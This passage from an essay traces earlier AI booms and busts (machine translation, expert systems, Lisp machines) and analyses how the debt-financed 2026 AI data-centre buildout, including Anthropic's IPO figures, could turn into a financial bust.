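DARPA abandoned its self-driving vehicle at the end of 1987 and shifted its attention to fast numerical computing, though work it had funded at Carnegie Mellon helped later self-driving research. Failure was only part of the reason for the retreat, since speech recognition made good progress and the Reagan administration's budget cuts also contributed.

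Japan kept the Fifth Generation project going until 1992, at a cost of about ¥54 billion, or more than $400 million at the exchange rate of the time. Its engineers built parallel computers that ran logic programs, but ordinary processors had improved so much that few customers had a reason to buy specialized ones. The trade ministry eventually offered the software free to anyone.

### Why customers stopped buying

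The same problem ruined the market for Lisp machines. Lisp was the programming language that most American AI researchers used, and ordinary computers of the late 1970s ran it slowly. Two companies that grew out of MIT, Symbolics and Lisp Machines Inc., sold expensive workstations with processors designed for Lisp.

If a Lisp machine runs Lisp five times as fast as an ordinary workstation, and ordinary workstations double in speed every two years, the lead disappears in less than five years unless the maker keeps redesigning its processor. Makers of ordinary chips could spread the cost of each new design over far more customers. By 1987 general-purpose workstations from companies such as Sun ran Lisp well enough at a much lower price. The industry declined over several years, although popular histories describe a half-billion-dollar business vanishing in one. Lisp Machines Inc. went bankrupt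 in 1987, while Symbolics lasted until 1993.

Expert-system software failed for a different reason. Companies that bought it to replace scarce experts had to hire other scarce experts to maintain the rules. In 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff looking after its internal expert systems. Even at $100,000 a year each, they would have cost about $6 million a year, well below the savings DEC claimed. Employing them made sense for a large manufacturer with thousands of complicated orders, but few other companies could afford such a staff, especially as the boom had driven up the wages of AI specialists.

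Haigh compares expert systems with relational databases, which store information in linked tables. Both began as bold ideas in laboratories and reached the market through start-ups with university connections. Database companies such as Oracle became very successful because customers could use their products for almost any kind of record. An expert system had to be rebuilt, rule by rule, for each new subject.

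### How deep the second bust was

Historians agree more about this bust. Haigh calls it the real AI winter and describes it as a two-decade slump. By 2010, books mentioned artificial intelligence less than a third as often as at the 1980s peak. From 1995 to 2010, no one received the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for work in AI.

But these figures partly measure how popular the term "AI" was. Researchers continued to work on neural networks and statistical methods under labels such as "machine learning" and "pattern recognition". Denning and Lewis count this work as AI and date the next boom from the early 1990s, when Haigh's winter had hardly begun. Haigh also warns that the slump may not have extended to other countries, since AI funding and publications in South Korea rose steadily in the late 1980s and early 1990s. AI kept its place in teaching too. The ACM's 1991 model curriculum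 included it among ten subjects that every computing student should cover.

A summary of a later article by Haigh, in Communications of the ACM's *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now*, describes AI as more pluralistic between the booms, because loss of faith in the dominant approaches made room for new ideas. So the winter probably hurt research as a whole much less than it hurt the companies and laboratories committed to expert systems.

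### From promise to withdrawal

Machine translation, expert systems and Strategic Computing all followed the same sequence. A demonstration worked on a small, carefully chosen problem, and its builders or sponsors promised that the method would soon work on the full problem. The full problem turned out to need far more knowledge about the world, which people had to supply or correct by hand. Sponsors then compared the cost with that of human translators, conventional engineering or ordinary workstations.

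According to Haigh, early AI was so exposed when this happened because it was concentrated in a few laboratories, needed expensive computers, and had produced little that anyone else would pay for. Its researchers depended on persuading a handful of government sponsors that a spectacular success was close. In the 1980s private customers also paid, but many had bought the same kind of product on the same promise, so they were disappointed at about the same time.

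None of these decisions required a view on whether machines could think. Dreyfus had published his objections to AI a year before the translation report, but a sponsor needed only to see that a human translator was cheaper. The withdrawals are therefore poor evidence about what is possible. Useful automatic translation did arrive, as Yngve had expected, but it took about forty years and depended on learning from large collections of translated text instead of handwritten rules. The committee was right that the methods of 1966 would not soon produce it, and the agencies that had paid for those methods withdrew their funding long before it arrived.

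## How a failed bet could cause a new bust

The agencies that paid for machine translation could stop when they lost patience, and few other people lost money. The companies betting on AGI cannot stop so cheaply. They have borrowed to build data centres and signed contracts for computing power that run into the 2030s, so a disappointment would also hurt their lenders, suppliers and shareholders. It could spread in six steps:

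1. Companies expect AI to gain valuable abilities, so they build data centres before they have the revenue to pay for them.
2. The spending outgrows the cash their businesses bring in, and they borrow the rest.
3. The chips lose their value within a few years, so the revenue has to arrive quickly.
4. Revenue falls short, or AI improves more slowly than investors expected.
5. Share prices fall and lenders charge more.
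6. Companies cancel orders, investors put off funding rounds, and laboratories cut research jobs.

By late November 2026 companies had borrowed heavily to build ahead of revenue, and many of their share prices had dropped. Nobody could yet tell whether revenue would fall short, and construction had not stopped.

### Spending before the revenue exists

In *Financing the AI Buildout*, Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), a finance professor at Columbia Business School, estimates that the American data-centre boom will cost about $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032. He expects companies to complete 183 gigawatts of data centres by 2032 at about $41 billion per gigawatt, or about $7.5 trillion. The rest is early spending on projects that will open later.

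The total averages 3.6 per cent of American GDP a year. CNA's *Financing of historic AI buildout raises systemic risks in US, researcher says* gives Van Nieuwerburgh's figure for the railways of the late 1800s, the next most expensive case, as 2.2 per cent. Such estimates can change quickly. His draft from March 2026 had put the cost of the AI buildout at $8.2 trillion.

Companies justify these sums by what AI may soon do. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Eyes $40 Trillion Market as Revenue Surges Ahead of IPO*, Anthropic tells investors that its potential market is all knowledge work, worth $40 trillion a year, or about a third of the world economy. At the rate of April to June 2026, its sales over a full year would be about 0.1 per cent of that $40 trillion.

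*What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) uses spending on AI to estimate the growth that would justify it. In its scenarios, AI adds between 5 and 58 percentage points to total GDP growth by 2030. Windfall Trust's *Brief #13* contrasts this method with the economist Daron Acemoglu's task-by-task estimate, in which AI adds about 0.7 percentage points to productivity over a decade.

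When companies are racing one another, their spending is a poor guide to what they expect. *The AI investment race* (2026), by Phurichai Rungcharoenkitkul of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, models a market where a few winners take most of the revenue. A simpler textbook contest shows how such a race leads to overspending. Suppose five companies compete for profits of $1 trillion, which are divided in proportion to what each spends. Each does best by spending $160 billion if the others do the same, so together they spend $800 billion. If the profits turn out to be only $600 billion, the companies together lose $200 billion, although each made a sensible choice given what it expected.

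In Rungcharoenkitkul's model, companies invest about 1.5 times as much as would be best for society, and about three times as much if demand responds less to lower prices. These multiples depend on his assumption that a few companies will dominate. If he is right, companies are less confident that AGI is near than the size of the boom suggests.

### Borrowing to build

Five companies do most of the building: Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Van Nieuwerburgh puts their combined capital expenditure, the money they spend on long-lived assets, at about $97 billion in 2020 and more than $400 billion in 2025. He expects it to exceed $800 billion in 2026 and, for the first time, to be more than the cash their operations bring in.

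The Week's *The AI bubble* reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta had borrowed about $214 billion in 2026, up from $83 billion in 2025, and that total AI-related borrowing in the United States had reached $850 billion. Smaller companies that rent out AI computing, such as CoreWeave and Nebius, owed about $100 billion, nine times their annual revenue.

Some of the debt does not appear in the technology companies' accounts. Meta, for example, sold 80 per cent of its stake in Hyperion, a data-centre project costing about $30 billion. In such arrangements, outside investors own much of the building, lenders supply most of the money, and the technology company pays rent. In his March draft, Van Nieuwerburgh put the debt on data-centre buildings and their power supply at perhaps 70 to 80 per cent of their value. If debt is 75 per cent of a building's value, a 25 per cent fall in that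 value wipes out the owners' stake. If debt is 40 per cent, the value would have to fall by 60 per cent to do the same.

These loans are fairly safe as long as a rich tenant keeps paying the rent. But several layers of owners and lenders depend on the same few tenants, and outsiders can't easily see who would bear a loss. Van Nieuwerburgh told reporters that this opacity reminded him somewhat of the mortgage finance that failed before the 2007–2009 recession. He also wrote that financial distress was not necessarily imminent.

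### Suppliers that finance their customers

In circular financing, a supplier invests in a customer that buys its products. Világgazdaság's *Egymásnak adják a milliárdokat az AI-óriások* (2026), a Hungarian report, describes one such arrangement from February 2026. Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, with $15 billion up front and the rest subject to conditions. In the same deal, OpenAI added $100 billion over eight years to its contract for Amazon's computing services.

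If OpenAI spread the $100 billion evenly, it would pay Amazon $12.5 billion a year. Amazon's first instalment would cover a little over one year of payments, and its whole investment would cover four years. OpenAI has to get the other half of the money from customers or other investors, so the arrangement can delay the need for real demand but not remove it.

BIS economists measured these ties in a bulletin published on 1 October 2026. *L'IA se finance à 55% en circuit fermé*, Boursorama's French summary, reports that between 2021 and 2025 the 1,246 AI companies they studied got 55.2 per cent of their funding, by value, from other AI companies. Deals in which an investor also traded with the company made up 16.1 per cent of deals between AI companies, but 46.4 per cent of their value.

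The bulletin counts an entire funding round as circular if any investor in it is also a supplier or customer. If a chipmaker puts $1 billion into a $10 billion round, all $10 billion counts. The percentages therefore show how often financial and commercial ties overlap, not how much money moved in a circle.

Such deals can make business sense. Hindustan Times' *The interlinked AI business empire and its economics* explains that a supplier can see how fast a customer uses its products, so it may judge the customer's prospects better than a bank can. A customer may also invest in a supplier to secure scarce supplies.

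When a supplier finances a customer that then fails, the supplier loses sales and its investment falls in value. Before the telecoms bubble burst, the equipment makers Lucent and Nortel lent network operators the money to buy their equipment. The chipmaker Nvidia now has similar exposure. It owns shares in CoreWeave, sells it chips, and has promised to buy up to $6.3 billion of its unsold computing capacity by 2032. Liu and Mishra's *Who's paying whom?* adds that Nvidia is investing $30 billion in OpenAI and guaranteeing up to $105 billion for an OpenAI data centre in Ohio.

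### What the chips have to earn

Railway track lasts for decades, but an AI chip may lose most of its value in a few years as newer chips do the same work more cheaply. Computing equipment is the part of a large AI data centre that ages fastest, and Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that it makes up about two thirds of the cost.

Suppose that chips cost P, investors require a return of r a year, and the chips are useful for n years. To break even, the owner has to earn the same amount A each year:

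A = P × r / (1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ)

For $1 trillion of chips at a 10 per cent cost of capital, A is about $264 billion a year over five years, or $402 billion a year over three. The owner must have this much left after paying for electricity, staff and other running costs. If those costs take 40 per cent of revenue, customers have to pay about $440 billion a year over five years, or $670 billion a year over three.

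The life of the chips matters much more than a small change in the required return. Raising the return to 12 per cent adds about $14 billion to the annual earnings needed over five years, while shortening the chips' life from five years to three adds $138 billion. If an owner expects to earn $264 billion a year for five years but the chips become worthless after three, the earnings are worth only about $656 billion at the time of purchase, and the owner loses the other $344 billion of the purchase price.

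Even $264 billion a year may be too low a target for the early years, because rents for old chips tend to fall when better ones come out. If the owner's earnings fall by a fifth each year, the owner has to earn about $377 billion in the first year to break even in five years. But a shortage of computing power can keep old chips profitable for longer, and Anthropic reports that customers have consistently wanted more than it could supply.

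Van Nieuwerburgh calculates that the AI industry as a whole would have to bring in about $3.7 trillion a year by 2032 to give investors the return they expect. He puts the combined annual revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at around $100 billion, which would have to grow by roughly 80 per cent a year to reach that total. The $100 billion leaves out what other companies earn from AI. If the industry's current revenue were $300 billion, it would have to grow by about 52 per cent a year, which is still very fast to sustain for six years.

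### What Anthropic's accounts show

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic filed the prospectus for its first sale of shares to the public. Its revenue was $16.286 billion in the six months to 30 June, about 14 times as much as a year earlier, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses and $131.7 billion cash*. The Week also gives $16.3 billion for the first half of the year, but later mistakenly uses that figure for the first nine months.

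The Week may have mixed this up with another figure in the filing. *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic's business after IPO announcement* (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026) reports that five customers accounted for about 25 per cent of revenue in the nine months to 30 September. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals $80.7B Net Loss* cites a report that Anthropic told prospective investors its third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion. If so, revenue for the nine months was about $33 billion, twice The Week's figure.

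Anthropic's revenue growth has slowed from a very high rate. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books on what it costs to build* gives revenue for April to June as $11.6 billion, which leaves about $4.7 billion for January to March. Revenue rose about 150 per cent in the second quarter and, if the third-quarter figure is right, about 45 per cent in the third. At 45 per cent a quarter, revenue would still more than quadruple in a year.

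The reported net loss of $80.7 billion for the half-year is misleading because about $72.4 billion of it is an accounting charge. The charge arose because Anthropic's valuation rose, which made the loans that investors can convert into its shares more valuable. The operating loss for the half-year was $693 million, and the second quarter had an operating profit of close to $1 billion.

Anthropic's contracts for future computing power are a greater risk. Muppidi and Hirsch say the contracts could total up to $807 billion, though Anthropic can cancel some of them. IBTimes UK, citing Business Insider, reports at least $265.6 billion in fixed or guaranteed minimum payments up to June 2030. Spread evenly over four years, that is about $66 billion a year, about as much as Anthropic would take in if its revenue stayed at the third-quarter level. Anthropic would then have to pay its staff and all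 its other costs out of its cash, which was $131.7 billion at the end of June.

Customers have made few such commitments. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Boasts $16B In H1 Sales Despite $80.7B Net Loss* reports that about 80 per cent of first-half revenue came from customers who pay for what they use, and many can cut back at any time. The Week adds that a significant portion of Anthropic's customers are AI start-ups that depend on venture capital. If that funding ran out, Anthropic would lose revenue even if its models were as good as ever.

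A slowdown in research progress could hurt Anthropic's valuation before it hurt sales. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026) reports that some investors were valuing the company at about $1.5 trillion, down from roughly $2 trillion a week earlier. Even the lower figure is about 22 times annualized third-quarter revenue. Investors pay that much because they expect rapid growth, and much of that growth depends on future models doing work that current ones cannot.

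The wider economy shows little sign yet of such growth. In July 2026 the Federal Reserve (2026) found limited signs of a broad transformation in American output and employment. The Week cites a Bank of England estimate that companies adopting AI had raised their productivity by just 0.5 per cent over three years. New technologies often take longer than that to pay off, but investors who must recover the cost of chips in three to five years may not be able to wait.

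### The market falls of October and November 2026

Shares in companies that rent out AI computing fell first. NDTV Profit reports that CoreWeave, Nebius and IREN all lost more than 30 per cent in October. *Investors Are Getting Palpably Nervous About the AI Industry's Financial Situation* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that Alphabet lost well over half a trillion dollars of market value in the last week of the month, its largest fall ever. The Week reports that companies on the Nasdaq exchange lost $1.3 trillion in November. By then Oracle and CoreWeave were 70 per cent below their peaks and Nvidia was 38 per cent below its peak, despite a slight recent recovery.

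Doubts about AI were only part of the cause. Ma (2026), in *How many canaries have we killed in the coal mine?*, reports that the Iran war and oil prices had pushed bond yields to their highest in more than 20 years, and that the Federal Reserve was raising interest rates. Higher rates reduce the present value of distant profits, so they would have hurt AI shares even if investors still expected the same profits.

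Lenders were worried too. The price of credit default swaps on CoreWeave, which pay out if the company fails to repay its debts, rose sharply. CoreWeave's chief executive replied that its orders more than covered its debts, and Nvidia's chief executive said it needed no financial backstop. Both men had reasons to reassure investors, including Nvidia's stake in CoreWeave.

A fall in a company's share price can create new difficulties for the business. A company whose shares have lost 70 per cent of their value has to issue more than three times as many to raise the same sum, which leaves existing shareholders with a smaller part of the company. If it borrows instead, a rise in its interest rate from 9 to 12 per cent costs an extra $300 million a year on every $10 billion borrowed. Companies that could have repaid their debts at the old share prices and interest rates may be unable to do so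 at the new ones.

Raising money was harder by late October, but still possible. Some companies postponed going public, and Liu and Mishra report that Firmus, an Australian data-centre builder with Nvidia as an investor, abandoned its plan to list. But Meta was trying to raise up to $95 billion by selling shares, and SpaceX had arranged a $40 billion deal to lease chips and servers.

### Who would lose their funding

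If the large companies cut their orders, their suppliers would lose sales, and the smaller companies that depend on those suppliers for investment would lose funding. Some owners of AI chips would have to sell them to repay loans. As Rungcharoenkitkul points out, AI hardware is specialised and has few buyers outside the industry, so a rush of sales would push prices down and increase losses. Lower prices would also reduce the value of the chips that secure other loans.

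Research would be an obvious place to save money, because it pays off later than serving customers, if it does at all. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that, of the $8.9 billion Anthropic spent on computing in the first half of the year, $2.4 billion went to serving customers and at least $5.9 billion to training, research and its own use of Claude. Without the $5.9 billion, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $5.2 billion instead of a loss of $693 million.

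Long contracts limit how much a company can save this way, because it may have to pay for computing power it no longer needs. The company might then use the spare capacity for research but employ fewer people to do it. If chip rents collapsed, a university that could not afford to train a large model at 2026 prices might be able to at a quarter of the cost, provided it still had funding.

If the bet on scaling fails, companies pursuing alternatives could suffer first. Those working on world models or new ways of learning have little or no revenue and depend on new rounds of investment. After the slump in expert systems, loss of faith in that method made room for others only because universities and a few patient sponsors kept funding research.

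The damage would extend beyond the AI industry. According to Columbia Business School, AI infrastructure accounted for nearly all observed growth in American GDP by late 2025. Josh Bivens of the Economic Policy Institute, an American research organisation, estimates that a $10 trillion fall in share values would reduce consumer spending by about $200 billion, or 0.65 per cent of GDP. Halving the investment Van Nieuwerburgh projects would cut spending by another 1.8 per cent of GDP. American output would fall by less, since many of the chips come from Taiwan.

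Economists disagree about whether lenders would make this much worse. The BIS warns that an AI bust could disrupt credit as badly as the 2008 crisis did, according to The Next Web's *The BIS warns an AI bust could hit credit markets* (2026). Bivens doubts that the financing is as fragile as it was in the housing bubble. Even lenders may not know how fragile it is, because so many of the loans are private.

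### Why a bust does not need impossibility

Denning and Lewis connected a bust to the possibility that machines can never have general intelligence. But whether AGI is possible and whether the investments pay off are separate questions, and together they give four cases:

| | Returns cover the investment | Returns fall short |
|---|---|---|
| **People can build AGI** | No bust | Bust, although AGI is possible |
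| **Nobody can build AGI** | No bust, because lesser machines earn enough | Bust, as Denning and Lewis feared |

A bust is possible in the top row because AGI might arrive too late to help today's investors. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey expected it in 2050, if it comes this century. At a 10 per cent cost of capital, a dollar earned in 2050 is worth about 10 cents in 2026, and chips bought in 2026 will have been scrapped many years before then. AGI might also arrive soon but disappoint investors, if several companies offered equally good systems and competition forced prices down to cost. Customers would then get most of the benefit.

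Fortune (2026) reports that the BIS compares the AI boom with the canal mania of the 1830s, the British railway bubble of the 1840s and the dot-com crash of 2000. Canals, railways and the internet all worked, but investors put in more money than the projects could repay in time.

Little of the risk may come from AGI being impossible, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that people can build AGI, and the chance that returns fall short is 40 per cent if they can build it and 70 per cent if they can't. The total chance of a shortfall is then 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.7, or 43 per cent. Only 7 of those 43 points come from the case in which AGI is impossible.

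A convincing proof that AGI is impossible would probably frighten investors, but they could withdraw without one if they expected that the next few years of revenue would not cover what they are owed. A bust would not be evidence that AGI is impossible, just as the dot-com crash was not evidence against online shopping.

### Why there might be no bust

The best reason to doubt that a bust is coming is how much customers already pay for AI that falls short of AGI. Anthropic's revenue grew from $386 million in 2024 to $4.6 billion in 2025, and by the middle of 2026 it was earning $4.6 billion in about five weeks. It kept about 85 cents of every dollar after the direct cost of serving customers, and 66 cents after also paying its marketing costs and the companies that resell its models. More than 11,900 customers had each brought in at least $100,000 in the previous year.

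Whether these margins are large enough depends on whether research counts as a running cost. Anthropic would already be very profitable if it could stop training new models and keep its customers. But if customers move to whichever company has the best model, it has to keep paying for research. Serving margins alone don't show which case is closer to the truth, and a company would find out only by cutting research.

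Many earlier warnings of a collapse were wrong. Ma quotes the market strategist Dan Greenhaus, who said that investors had treated each new sign of weakness in the previous three years as the end of the boom, but that shares had gone on to new highs. Greenhaus still doubted that every company could keep raising money as interest rates rose. Three years is also too short a record to rule out a bust, since the railway and dot-com booms went on for years before they ended.

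The largest companies can absorb heavy losses because they make money from advertising, software and online shopping. The Daily Star's *AI dreams crash into stark $7tn reality* reported in May 2026 that about $7.5 trillion of funding might be available through 2030 for data centres costing $6.6 trillion. That calculation assumed the large technology companies would put all their operating cash flow into data centres, leaving nothing for dividends or other investment. It also predates the autumn's falls, so it shows that the money exists but not that its owners will keep spending it on data centres.

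Earlier in the boom, Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees judged in the BIS bulletin *Financing the AI boom* that the risks to the financial system were moderate, provided that AI companies met high earnings expectations. Rungcharoenkitkul, whose model predicts overinvestment, accepts that demand for AI could be vast, but he worries that with each new data centre, AI must deliver larger productivity gains to pay for them all. The Business Times' *AI investment race could turn debt-fuelled boom to bust* quotes his conclusion that a larger boom is "both more likely to disappoint and more damaging when it does".

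### How it would differ from the earlier busts

In 2026 five companies are spending about as much every 11 hours as the Strategic Computing Initiative spent in ten years, without adjusting for inflation. When the earlier booms ended, laboratories and specialist firms lost money, but this had little effect on the wider economy. A bust now could reduce pension savings, raise the cost of credit and slow American growth.

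Different people would also make the decision to withdraw support. A few officials could end support for machine translation after reading a report. Today thousands of investors and lenders can change their minds in a day, as the October falls showed. A low share price can then stop a company's plans before anyone has judged whether its research is working.

The technology itself would probably survive better. Unlike early AI, LLMs have many paying customers and earn more than they cost to serve. A bust might force providers to raise prices or merge, but models already trained would still work. In that respect the bust would resemble the dot-com crash more than the end of expert systems, which customers gave up because they cost too much to maintain.

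Railways still carried trains after their shareholders were ruined, but less of the AI hardware would remain useful. Most of the money spent on a data centre goes on chips that will soon be obsolete, as Lisp machines were once ordinary workstations overtook them in the 1980s. The buildings and power connections would last longer. Whoever bought them cheaply could fill them with newer chips, and might use those chips to pursue AGI by a method that today's investors had not backed.
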